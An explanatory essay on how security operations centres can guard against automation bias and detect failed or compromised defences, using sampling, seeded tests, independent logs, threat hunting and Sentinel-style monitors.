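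Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday's review *Humans and Automation* distinguishes how many processes a SOC automates from how much independence the software has in each one. It recommends more independence for well-defined processes and less severe threats, and human management of ambiguous ones. Their companion paper, *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), proposes four conditions for successful automation: SOCs should choose it by task and by process, appraise how well it performs, and train analysts on it.

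Analysts may not welcome a mix of human and automated handling. In a survey of 720 analysts reported in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025), respondents preferred either entirely human or fully automated handling to anything in between. This preference is a practical obstacle to combining the two, though it is not evidence of what works. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually.

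A SOC could give some whole cases to software and others to people, instead of splitting every case between them. Analysts would then investigate their cases from start to finish rather than spend their shifts approving summaries. The survey did not test this arrangement, but it seems to fit better with what the analysts wanted.

### Displays that show doubt, missing data and the cost of a miss

The review *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* lists features, drawn from the literature, that may help analysts judge automated advice. Tools should show their past reliability, their confidence in each recommendation, the reasons for their decisions and the options they rejected. Experimental support for these requirements is mixed.

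*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared interface designs and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Showing its past performance did not have this benefit, and people still tended to follow it when it was wrong. In a SOC, past performance could also mislead operators, because the record leaves out undiscovered misses. A display of past performance should at least state how many known attacks the figure is based on and how the team looked for misses.

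Showing how confident a system is helps people least in catching the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The medical review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI showed high certainty.

More detail may also change how often people follow advice without improving their choice of when to follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported this result from an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of trials, including about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the correct advice. At best they were right in 64% of trials, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time.

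A display can instead connect the machine's confidence to what a mistake would cost. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing three things: a corrected probability that an alert is real, a warning when that probability is uncertain, and a recommendation based on the relative costs of errors. The recommendation is to escalate an alert when the probability reaches:

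threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. With the earlier figures of $500 for an examination and $200,000 for a missed intruder, it would be about 0.25%. At that lower threshold, the analyst should investigate an alert that is "98% likely to be harmless", even though it sounds safe to close, because the remaining 2% is above 0.25%.

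Chowdhury and Tanvir compared three rules for escalating alerts on a standard set of network records. The usual rule required a probability of at least 50%. A second rule, meant to represent an analyst misled by uncorrected confidence scores, required 70%. The proposed rule used corrected probabilities and the 9% threshold.

| Detection model and rule | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
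| Logistic regression, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Logistic regression, proposed rule | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest, 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Random forest, proposed rule | 77 | 18,007 |

The proposed rule cut misses by 90% with one model and 99.7% with the other, while false alarms rose by 57% and 50% respectively. These results come from a simulation in which a fixed rule made every decision and no person saw a display. A study with 40 participants is planned to test whether analysts would follow the recommendations. The simulation is good evidence for choosing a threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of error is, but it provides almost no evidence about the interface.

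The uncertainty warning did not affect these results because it applied to alerts with probabilities between 45% and 55%, all of which were already above the 9% threshold. A warning based on closeness to the threshold in use would have more effect. The test data contained tens of thousands of attacks, so the increase in false alarms could be much more burdensome in a SOC where only one alert in 10,000 is real.

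None of this helps an analyst whose detector has raised no alert. The most useful display for her may be one that distinguishes "no alerts" from "no data". The hospital's dashboard could replace its green mark with a message that 212 of 220 servers are sending logs and that one file server last sent any at 02:10. At Equifax, showing how much traffic the inspection device could read might have revealed the expired certificate months earlier.

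Such a display would produce alarms of its own, because servers also stop reporting during maintenance. If analysts see eight missing servers every night, they will learn to ignore them, so somebody has to explain or repair each gap. An intruder who controls the management server could also falsify the time of the last log, so the display is more trustworthy if it gets that time by a separate route.

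### Reviewing a sample of what the software handled

Analysts can review some of the cases that software has closed, even when nothing seems wrong. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) makes this a requirement in its design for submarines. There, a fire control technician would watch a display covering nearly a thousand networked devices while also helping to track vessels and plan the use of weapons. The technician could not review every automated decision, particularly when the submarine was manoeuvring through crowded water.

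The design estimates how busy the operator is from data the submarine already records. More than 15 vessels nearby, or three manoeuvres within an hour, would indicate a high workload. The software would then choose one of four levels of review for each case: handling it automatically and keeping a record, asking the operator to check the riskiest step, asking for a full audit, or sending it to experts ashore if communications allow.

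Hiding cases from a busy submarine operator could leave her unaware of an attack during the most dangerous part of a voyage. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate exposure to attack separately from workload. When the submarine's external connections are active, the software lowers its threshold for showing her a case, even if she is busy. It also keeps every case it handled and periodically requires her to review a sample.

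They present the central claim, that such data can predict how well a person will review cases, as a hypothesis to test. They don't test compulsory sampling either, but they expect it to keep operators in practice and make the automation's reliability seem variable. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored automation better when its reliability varied, but that variation was real. A sample containing only correct decisions could have the opposite effect by giving operators even more reason to trust the software.

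For a SOC with 4,484 alerts a day, reviewing 1% of them would mean checking about 45. At ten minutes each, that would take seven and a half hours, or roughly one analyst's shift. A sample of that size will seldom contain a wrongly closed attack, so the review is useful mainly because it keeps analysts familiar with the original records and with how the software usually behaves.

How the SOC runs the review probably matters as much as how many cases it covers. If analysts choose the cases, they may choose short ones. If they see the software's verdict first, they could end up just approving it. Selecting cases at random and hiding the verdict until the analyst has recorded her own avoids both problems. It also limits the slower judge-first procedure to 45 cases.

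### Authority, staff and time

A person who doubts the system must be able to act on that doubt. Kahn and colleagues examine automation bias at the level of organisations as well as users and technical design, and the red-team tests described earlier show why the organisational level matters. Better displays would have helped Organisation A's analysts only a little without the authority to act as quickly as Organisation B's analysts did.

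How much authority an analyst needs depends on the cost of a mistaken action. Suppose isolating a workstation for an hour costs $200 in lost work and would prevent a $200,000 loss if an intruder is present. Isolation is worthwhile once the chance of an intruder exceeds 0.1%, so a tier 1 analyst should be able to do it without asking. If disconnecting a patient-record server costs $50,000, the same calculation gives a threshold of 25%, and the analyst should first call somebody who knows which wards depend on it. That person has to be reachable at night, or the analyst will have to wait.

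Managers also need to protect the time for checking. If they judge analysts by the number of alerts closed, an hour spent checking a server that has raised no alerts counts as no work. A rota could assign that hour to one analyst and give her alerts to someone else. A team of four would then lose a quarter of its triage capacity for that hour. Managers who will not accept that loss should not assume that the checks are taking place.

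Experience reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A SOC has good reason to give its hardest reviews to senior staff, but they too should see the evidence before the system's answer.

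A second reviewer is not necessarily independent of the first. In Skitka's experiment, pairs did not make significantly fewer omission errors than individuals. Two analysts who read the same AI summary may make the same mistake. The second analyst would probably be more useful if they examined different records, such as network connections instead of the server's own logs, and reached a verdict before discussing the case with the first.

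### Which decisions deserve the slower checks?

More suspicion can slow people's responses, as the vehicle experiment suggested, and make them raise more false alarms. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants doubted the AI indiscriminately and rejected so much correct advice that they did worse than the AI alone. It is therefore better to tell analysts which cases they must check and what evidence to use, and let them rely on their tools elsewhere, than to tell them to trust the tools less.

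The possible loss is a good guide to which closed alerts analysts should check. Suppose a ten-minute check costs $15 of an analyst's time, and one in 200,000 of the alerts that software closes is a real attack. If an attack on a workstation would cost $20,000, checking a closed alert saves an average of 10 cents, so the SOC shouldn't check it. If an attack on a server that controls the whole network would cost $5 million, the same check saves an average of $25 and is worthwhile. But if the analyst would recognise only half the attacks, perhaps because of hurrying, the check saves an average of $12.50, which is less than it costs.

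A SOC might reserve its checks along these lines:

| Decision | Check before acting |
|---|---|
| Close a routine alert about one workstation | None, apart from the random sample |
| Close an unexplained alert about a server that controls other machines | An analyst records a verdict from the original records before seeing the AI's |
| Declare a suspect device clean and keep using it | Someone examines evidence that an intruder on the device could not have altered |
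| Disconnect a system on which patients depend | Someone who knows the system confirms the decision within a fixed time |

These checks need not delay every response. When an action causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, the analyst can act first and investigate afterwards. For example, she might isolate a workstation at once, spend twenty minutes checking its records, and reconnect it if she finds an innocent explanation. Any intruder is cut off while she investigates, and the check delays only the workstation's return to normal use.

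## How can a team find out that its defence system has failed?

A team cannot rely on a compromised defence system to report its own failure, because whoever controls the system also controls what it reports. The team needs evidence from something the intruder does not control. CISA's warning about the Ivanti gateways, *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, applies this to buying equipment. The agencies write that if a device's own software can modify the tool that checks it, the owner can re-establish trust only by returning the device to the manufacturer. They recommend suppliers that let owners restore a device from trusted media, meaning a clean copy of the software from outside the device.

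A check's independence depends on how far the intruder has got. An intruder who controls one file server usually cannot alter the records on a network switch, but one who has taken over the whole domain may control both if the same administrator accounts manage them. Before relying on a check, a team should therefore list the passwords, servers and people that the check shares with the defence system.

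The table shows which kinds of false silence each check can reveal.

| Check | Detector does not recognise the attack | Detector is broken or switched off | Detector is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for missing data | No | Yes | Only if the intruder also interrupts the data |
| Seeded test | Yes, for the kinds of attack tested | Yes | Sometimes |
| Logs on a separate system | Only if somebody searches them | Yes, as a gap | Yes, if the intruder cannot alter the copy |
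| Comparing host and network evidence | Yes, if the attack crosses the network | Yes | Yes, unless the intruder controls both |
| Integrity check from outside the device | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Threat hunting | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if the hunter uses independent records |

### Is the data still arriving?

The simplest check is an alarm that goes off when an expected log stops arriving. It catches crashed sensors, full disks and, often, software that an intruder has switched off.

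Someone has to decide how long a device can go without sending records before an alarm goes off. A file server that sends 1,200 records an hour should never go ten minutes without sending one. A door controller that averages two records an hour will send none in about 14% of hours if its records arrive at random, so an alarm that checks for records every hour would go off about three times a day when nothing was wrong. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a short message that a device sends every few minutes whether or not anything has happened.

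A heartbeat proves only that the device can send messages. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes the Logging Reference Architecture that CISA released in August 2026. In it, CISA points out that a fully connected log source can still be useless in an incident because its data arrive late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps. One of the architecture's checklists covers whether a team can detect that its logging has degraded. The hospital could detect this by comparing each server's log delay, log volume and share of incomplete records with the previous week's.

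These alarms cover only the devices listed in an inventory. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) tells US federal agencies to check their log coverage against equipment inventories. By about the middle of 2027, agencies must reach the "advanced" level, which requires at least 90% of a system's devices to be in the inventory and at least 90% of those inventoried devices to have usable logs. An agency could meet both targets with usable logs from only 81% of a system's devices. Even at the highest level, where both minimums are 95%, it could lack usable logs from almost a tenth of them.

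The system that raises the alarm can fail too. The hospital's central log store could send a message every 15 minutes to a small service outside its network. If a message doesn't arrive, the service would phone the manager on call.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a harmless imitation attack used to check whether the detector and the people notice it. NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, the UK standard for organisations that run essential services, gives its top rating for alerting only to those that regularly test whether alerts appear promptly and reliably.

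A useful test also covers what happens after the alert. For example, a tester at the hospital might create a new administrator account at two in the morning. The team then checks whether the record reached the central store, whether a rule matched it, and whether the alert reached the analyst's queue. They also check when she opened it, what she concluded and, if she called somebody for permission to lock the account, whether they answered. A failure at each point needs a different repair, and a better detector would fix only one of them.

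CISA ran 13 such tests at the critical infrastructure organisation that had disabled its alert for new administrators. When the red team locked several administrators out of their accounts, the accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically, and CISA identified no active response from staff. When the team created administrator accounts on individual machines, software removed the accounts' administrator rights, but nothing detected the activity. Endpoint protection also deleted a well-known malicious file on a server that manages accounts for the whole network. CISA says such a discovery should trigger an urgent investigation.

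Anyone who recorded only whether the software undid the attack would have counted all of these as successes. But an intruder who can put a file on that server can probably do other things there, and staff who never hear about the file have no reason to look for anything else. CISA's testers also could not see everything the defenders did and had no independent group to assess the responses. A team running its own tests should therefore appoint someone independent to score how the defenders respond.

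The scorer, or another senior person, must know about each test in advance so that nobody disconnects a ward's server because of an imitation attack. The schedule should be kept off the SOC's systems, where an attacker could read it, as the red team at Organisation A read the analysts' email. Analysts also need a rule to treat every alert as real until the scorer confirms otherwise. Without one, frequent tests would give them a new excuse for dismissing a real attack.

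Passing a test is good evidence only that the system detects similar attacks. After a red-team test of a US federal agency, CISA (2024) reported that a "known-bad" approach, which looks for things already known to be malicious, had hampered the detection of other attack methods. A team that tests its detector only with well-known malicious files is measuring its performance on the attacks it is most likely to catch. A compromised detector may also pass, because an intruder who wants to stay hidden has no reason to suppress alerts about the team's simulated attack.

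If run often, seeded tests are much better at finding detectors that have stopped working. If a detector fails at a random moment and the team tests it every 30 days, a test will reveal the failure after 15 days on average. Weekly tests reduce the average to three and a half days.

### Records that the intruder cannot reach

An intruder who controls a server can delete its logs. If the server has already sent a copy elsewhere, the deletion achieves little, and the mismatch between the two sets of records is evidence of it. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with CISA, the NCSC and other agencies, recommends storing logs on a separate or segmented network and strictly limiting who can change or delete them. It also warns that a SIEM can be a single point of failure for detecting attacks.

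The NCSC asks for logging systems that can withstand threats comparable to those they are meant to identify. To get its top rating, an organisation must let analysts work only on copies of the logs, keep the master copy unaltered, and detect any change and trace it to a particular user or system. A team can detect changes by calculating a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. The hash has to be stored where an intruder can't replace it.

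A separate store can preserve only the records that reach it. Once an intruder controls a server, the server may send false records, and the store will keep them like any others. Records sent before the takeover are more trustworthy, so it helps if servers send each record within seconds rather than in a nightly batch.

ASD's ACSC also notes that an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. The US minimum is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, so an agency that keeps only the minimum could have no logs from the first six months of an incident discovered after 18 months.

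A team can compare the records from its servers with those from its network. Software on a server records what the server does, and network equipment records what passes between machines. If a file server's records show nothing unusual overnight but the network records show 40 gigabytes leaving it, one of the two is wrong or incomplete. If a server reports connections that the network equipment never recorded, the network sensor is probably missing some traffic. The NCSC requires both kinds of monitoring for its top rating.

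The overlap between two detectors also gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose that over a year the hospital's host software finds 12 intrusions and its network monitoring finds 10, with 8 found by both. The network monitoring caught 8 of the 12 that the host software found, or two-thirds. If it caught the same share of all intrusions, its 10 are two-thirds of a total of 15. The hospital knows of 14, so it has probably missed about one.

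The estimate is crude because the numbers are so small. It is also too low if the same attacks tend to escape both detectors, or if an alert from one prompts analysts to check the other and add the intrusion to both lists.

**Checking a device from outside.** An integrity check compares a device's files with a known good copy. It should run on another computer that reads the suspect device's disk or memory, or start the device from trusted media, so that the suspect software cannot influence the result. This is the best of these checks for exposing a compromised detector, but it does not show whether an uncompromised detector recognises attacks. It can also take a specialist hours, and some manufacturers make it impossible for owners to do. Teams should find out which of their devices they can check this way before they have reason to suspect one.

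### Threat hunting

Threat hunting is the only check on the list that looks for the intruder rather than for a fault in the defences. The UK's NCSC expects hunts to follow documented methods. An organisation that hunts less often than its risks warrant, for instance only after a tip-off from a reputable source, gets no more than a "partially achieved" rating. *Cyber Threat Hunting*, from the US counterintelligence centre also abbreviated NCSC, shows that NIST's catalogue of security controls lists threat hunting separately from system monitoring.

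A hunt usually begins with a hypothesis. The hospital's analyst might suppose that an intruder is using an employee's stolen password. If so, the records should show an account logging in from a new device or reading far more patient files than its owner's job requires. She searches three months of records in the separate store for accounts that fit, then asks their owners or managers for an explanation. This search could have found the intruder who had been copying patient records for six days, even though no rule had matched anything he did. If she finds a reliable pattern, she can turn it into a new detection rule, as the NCSC recommends.

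Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC: Observability and Threat Hunting Must Improve* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that "you can't hunt what you can't see". He advises organisations to look for patterns in attackers' behaviour as well as for particular addresses and files, which attackers can change quickly.

A hunt that finds nothing is modest evidence of safety. If there is a 2% chance that an intruder is in the network, and the hunt has a 50% chance of finding one, an empty result lowers the chance of an intruder to about 1%. But if the analyst misspelt a field name and her search could not have returned anything, the empty result doesn't lower the chance at all. She can guard against this by asking a colleague to plant a harmless record that the search should find. If the record doesn't appear, she should correct the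 search before drawing any conclusion about intruders.

### The Sentinel, a simpler monitor for physical systems

The physical behaviour of vehicles and machines is another source of evidence. The Sentinel in the truck experiment came from a project that had already flown a Sentinel on a drone. AFCEA's *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*, an article by Barry Horowitz of the University of Virginia, describes the flights in Georgia in December 2014. The researchers attacked their own drone to stop it from filming particular places. They changed its route, introduced errors into its GPS position and took control of its camera.

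The Sentinel looked for contradictions. If the drone received a command to point its camera one way but the camera pointed another, the Sentinel could identify an attack as the likely cause.

Horowitz argues that a Sentinel must be much less complex than the system it protects. The drone's detection functions were independent of one another and needed only 300 to 500 lines of code. An engineer can read that much code closely, but doing so for all the code that flies a drone is hardly practical. The University of Virginia's *A Multi-Sentinel Scheme To Protect a Weapons Research Lab* (2015), which takes its list of goals from a presentation by Horowitz, adds that a Sentinel can have many more security features than a team could afford to build into the whole system.

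The designers also used three copies instead of one. Each ran on a different manufacturer's computer board, with a different operating system and its own version of the software. Comparing their outputs could expose a corrupted copy, and every few seconds the system might switch control to a different copy.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each of three copies of Sentinel, independently of the others. The chance of corrupting at least two, and so outvoting the third, is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single Sentinel. The chance that exactly one copy is corrupt is 24%, and comparing the copies should reveal it. These figures hold only if the copies are independent. Three copies that read the same false GPS position would agree with one another, which is a reason to give them a second source, such as the drone's own motion sensors.

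Horowitz acknowledges that an attack on the Sentinel could make it miss attacks, report false ones or choose the wrong recovery. The design assumes that protecting the Sentinel is easier and cheaper than giving the drone the same protection. This is plausible for a small program with one job. But all the attacks he lists were on the drone or its data, so the flights provide little evidence of how well the Sentinel would withstand an attack.

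A SOC can use the same idea. The hospital, for example, could run a short program on a separate computer that compares the number of patient records leaving the database with the number of patients in the building. If 300 patients are on the wards and 40,000 records have left overnight, somebody should find out why, whatever the other detectors report. The program would miss an intruder who took only a few records, just as a Sentinel misses an attack that doesn't change anything it measures.

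### How much can a sample prove?

Suppose the hospital's SOC reviews 300 closed alerts chosen at random and finds no attacks among them. If a share *w* of all closed alerts are really attacks, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − *w*)ⁿ

With *n* = 300, this chance falls to 5% when *w* is about 1%. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample of 300 therefore does not rule out a miss rate of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this limit. A SOC that closes 4,000 alerts a day could have a clean sample and still be dismissing 40 attacks a day.

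The true share is probably much lower. If one closed alert in 10,000 is a real attack, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the SOC would have to review about 30,000 alerts. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one analyst's time.

It therefore makes sense to take a second sample where mistakes are more likely or more harmful. If one in 500 closed alerts about the hospital's most powerful servers is a real attack, a random sample of 300 has a 45% chance of including at least one attack. That sample wouldn't measure mistakes on ordinary workstations, so the team still needs some random cases from all its systems. Reviewers also need the original records. CISA's logging guidance treats an AI system's output as derived data, and Zorz quotes its advice to preserve the link to the original record so that people can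 review and challenge the result.

Seeded tests avoid the shortage of real attacks, because the team knows the right answer to every one. If the detector catches 45 of 50, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%, the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the result. In the 10,000-host example, even 50 tests would leave a wide range for the risk when there is no alert, from about 0.03% if sensitivity is 97% to about 0.23% if it is 78%.

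That interval covers only the kinds of attack in the test, in the proportions the team chose. Suppose the 50 tests consist of ten for each of five techniques, and all five misses involve the same technique. The detector caught 90% of the attacks overall, but it caught all of those using four of the techniques and only half of those using the fifth. Even ten catches out of ten are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 69%. Running one identical test 50 times would be even less informative, because a rule that matches it once will normally match it every time.

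A few tests are enough to find a dead detector. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a detector has died, and that a working one has a 90% chance of catching each test, independently of the others. After one missed test, the chance that the detector is dead is 17%. After two in a row it is 67%, and after three it is 95%. A team that sees one missed test therefore has reason to repeat the test the same day.

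### A monthly plan for a small SOC

The hospital's four analysts together work about 600 hours a month. This plan takes about 46 of those hours, or 8%. The times are rough estimates.

| When | Check | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Explain every server or sensor that has stopped sending usable logs | 5 |
| About three times a week, on varying days | Run one unannounced seeded test and follow it to the analyst's decision | 8 |
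| Throughout the month | Review 75 randomly chosen closed alerts from the original records | 12.5 |
| First week | Compare the inventory with the devices in the network records and the devices that send logs | 4 |
| Second week | Compare host and network records for the five most important servers | 4 |
| Third week | Check one critical device from outside | 4 |
| Fourth week | Conduct one threat hunt, with a planted record to test the search | 8 |

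After four months the team will have completed about 50 seeded tests and reviewed 300 closed alerts, enough for the calculations above. A team of four can't easily keep tests secret from its own members, so the manager or a neighbouring hospital's security team should design and run them.

If the hospital can spare only 13 hours, it should keep the daily log check and the seeded tests. Both are good at finding detectors that have stopped working, which were the reason most of the intruders in the earlier example stayed hidden. The manager should then record that nobody is hunting for intruders or checking devices from outside, so that staff don't trust the remaining checks too much.

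### What to do when a check fails

A dead detector is a serious warning that calls for more than a restart in the network of 10,000 hosts, where intruders are on 100 hosts and 40 of them disable the detector. If accidents also kill the detectors on 1% of the 9,900 clean hosts, there are 99 more dead detectors, and 40 of the total of 139, or 29%, are on compromised hosts. Even if accidents killed 5% of the detectors on clean hosts, the share would be 7.5%, thirty times the 0.25% risk at which a $500 examination becomes worthwhile.

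The team should first copy the device's memory and disk, if it can, because a restart may destroy evidence. Until it knows the cause, it should discuss the problem by telephone or in person, in case an intruder is reading its messages.

Next, the team should change the detector's earlier clean results to "unknown". Suppose a seeded test fails on 14 May, having last succeeded on 2 May. If the detector simply crashed, the unknown period is at most those twelve days. If somebody compromised it, the test on 2 May proves little, and the unknown period goes back to the last successful check made from outside the device. An analyst can then search the separate logs and network records for that period, starting with the servers an intruder could use to do the most damage.

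If the team finds signs of compromise, CISA's advice for the Ivanti gateways is a sound model. CISA tells owners to assume that the intruder has full administrative control, isolate the affected machines, rebuild them and reset every password that may have been exposed. It also warns that deleting an intruder's accounts may not be enough, since the intruder may have left other ways back in. Cloud services need similar treatment, including replacing compromised access tokens, which can keep a user signed in. Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) lists the lack of procedures for replacing these tokens among the main shortcomings in CISA's two most recent tests.

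Some operators will want to stop work altogether. One of the drone pilots Horowitz describes would have ended the mission even after the system had responded to the attack, because parts of the attack might not have taken effect yet. A hospital can't switch off its patient records as easily. Its managers should decide in advance which systems can keep running under closer watch, and store a copy of the plan where staff can read it when the network is down.

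The detector's mark should turn green again only after the rebuilt detector passes a new test. The twelve days in May stay marked "unknown" unless records from other sources show what happened then.
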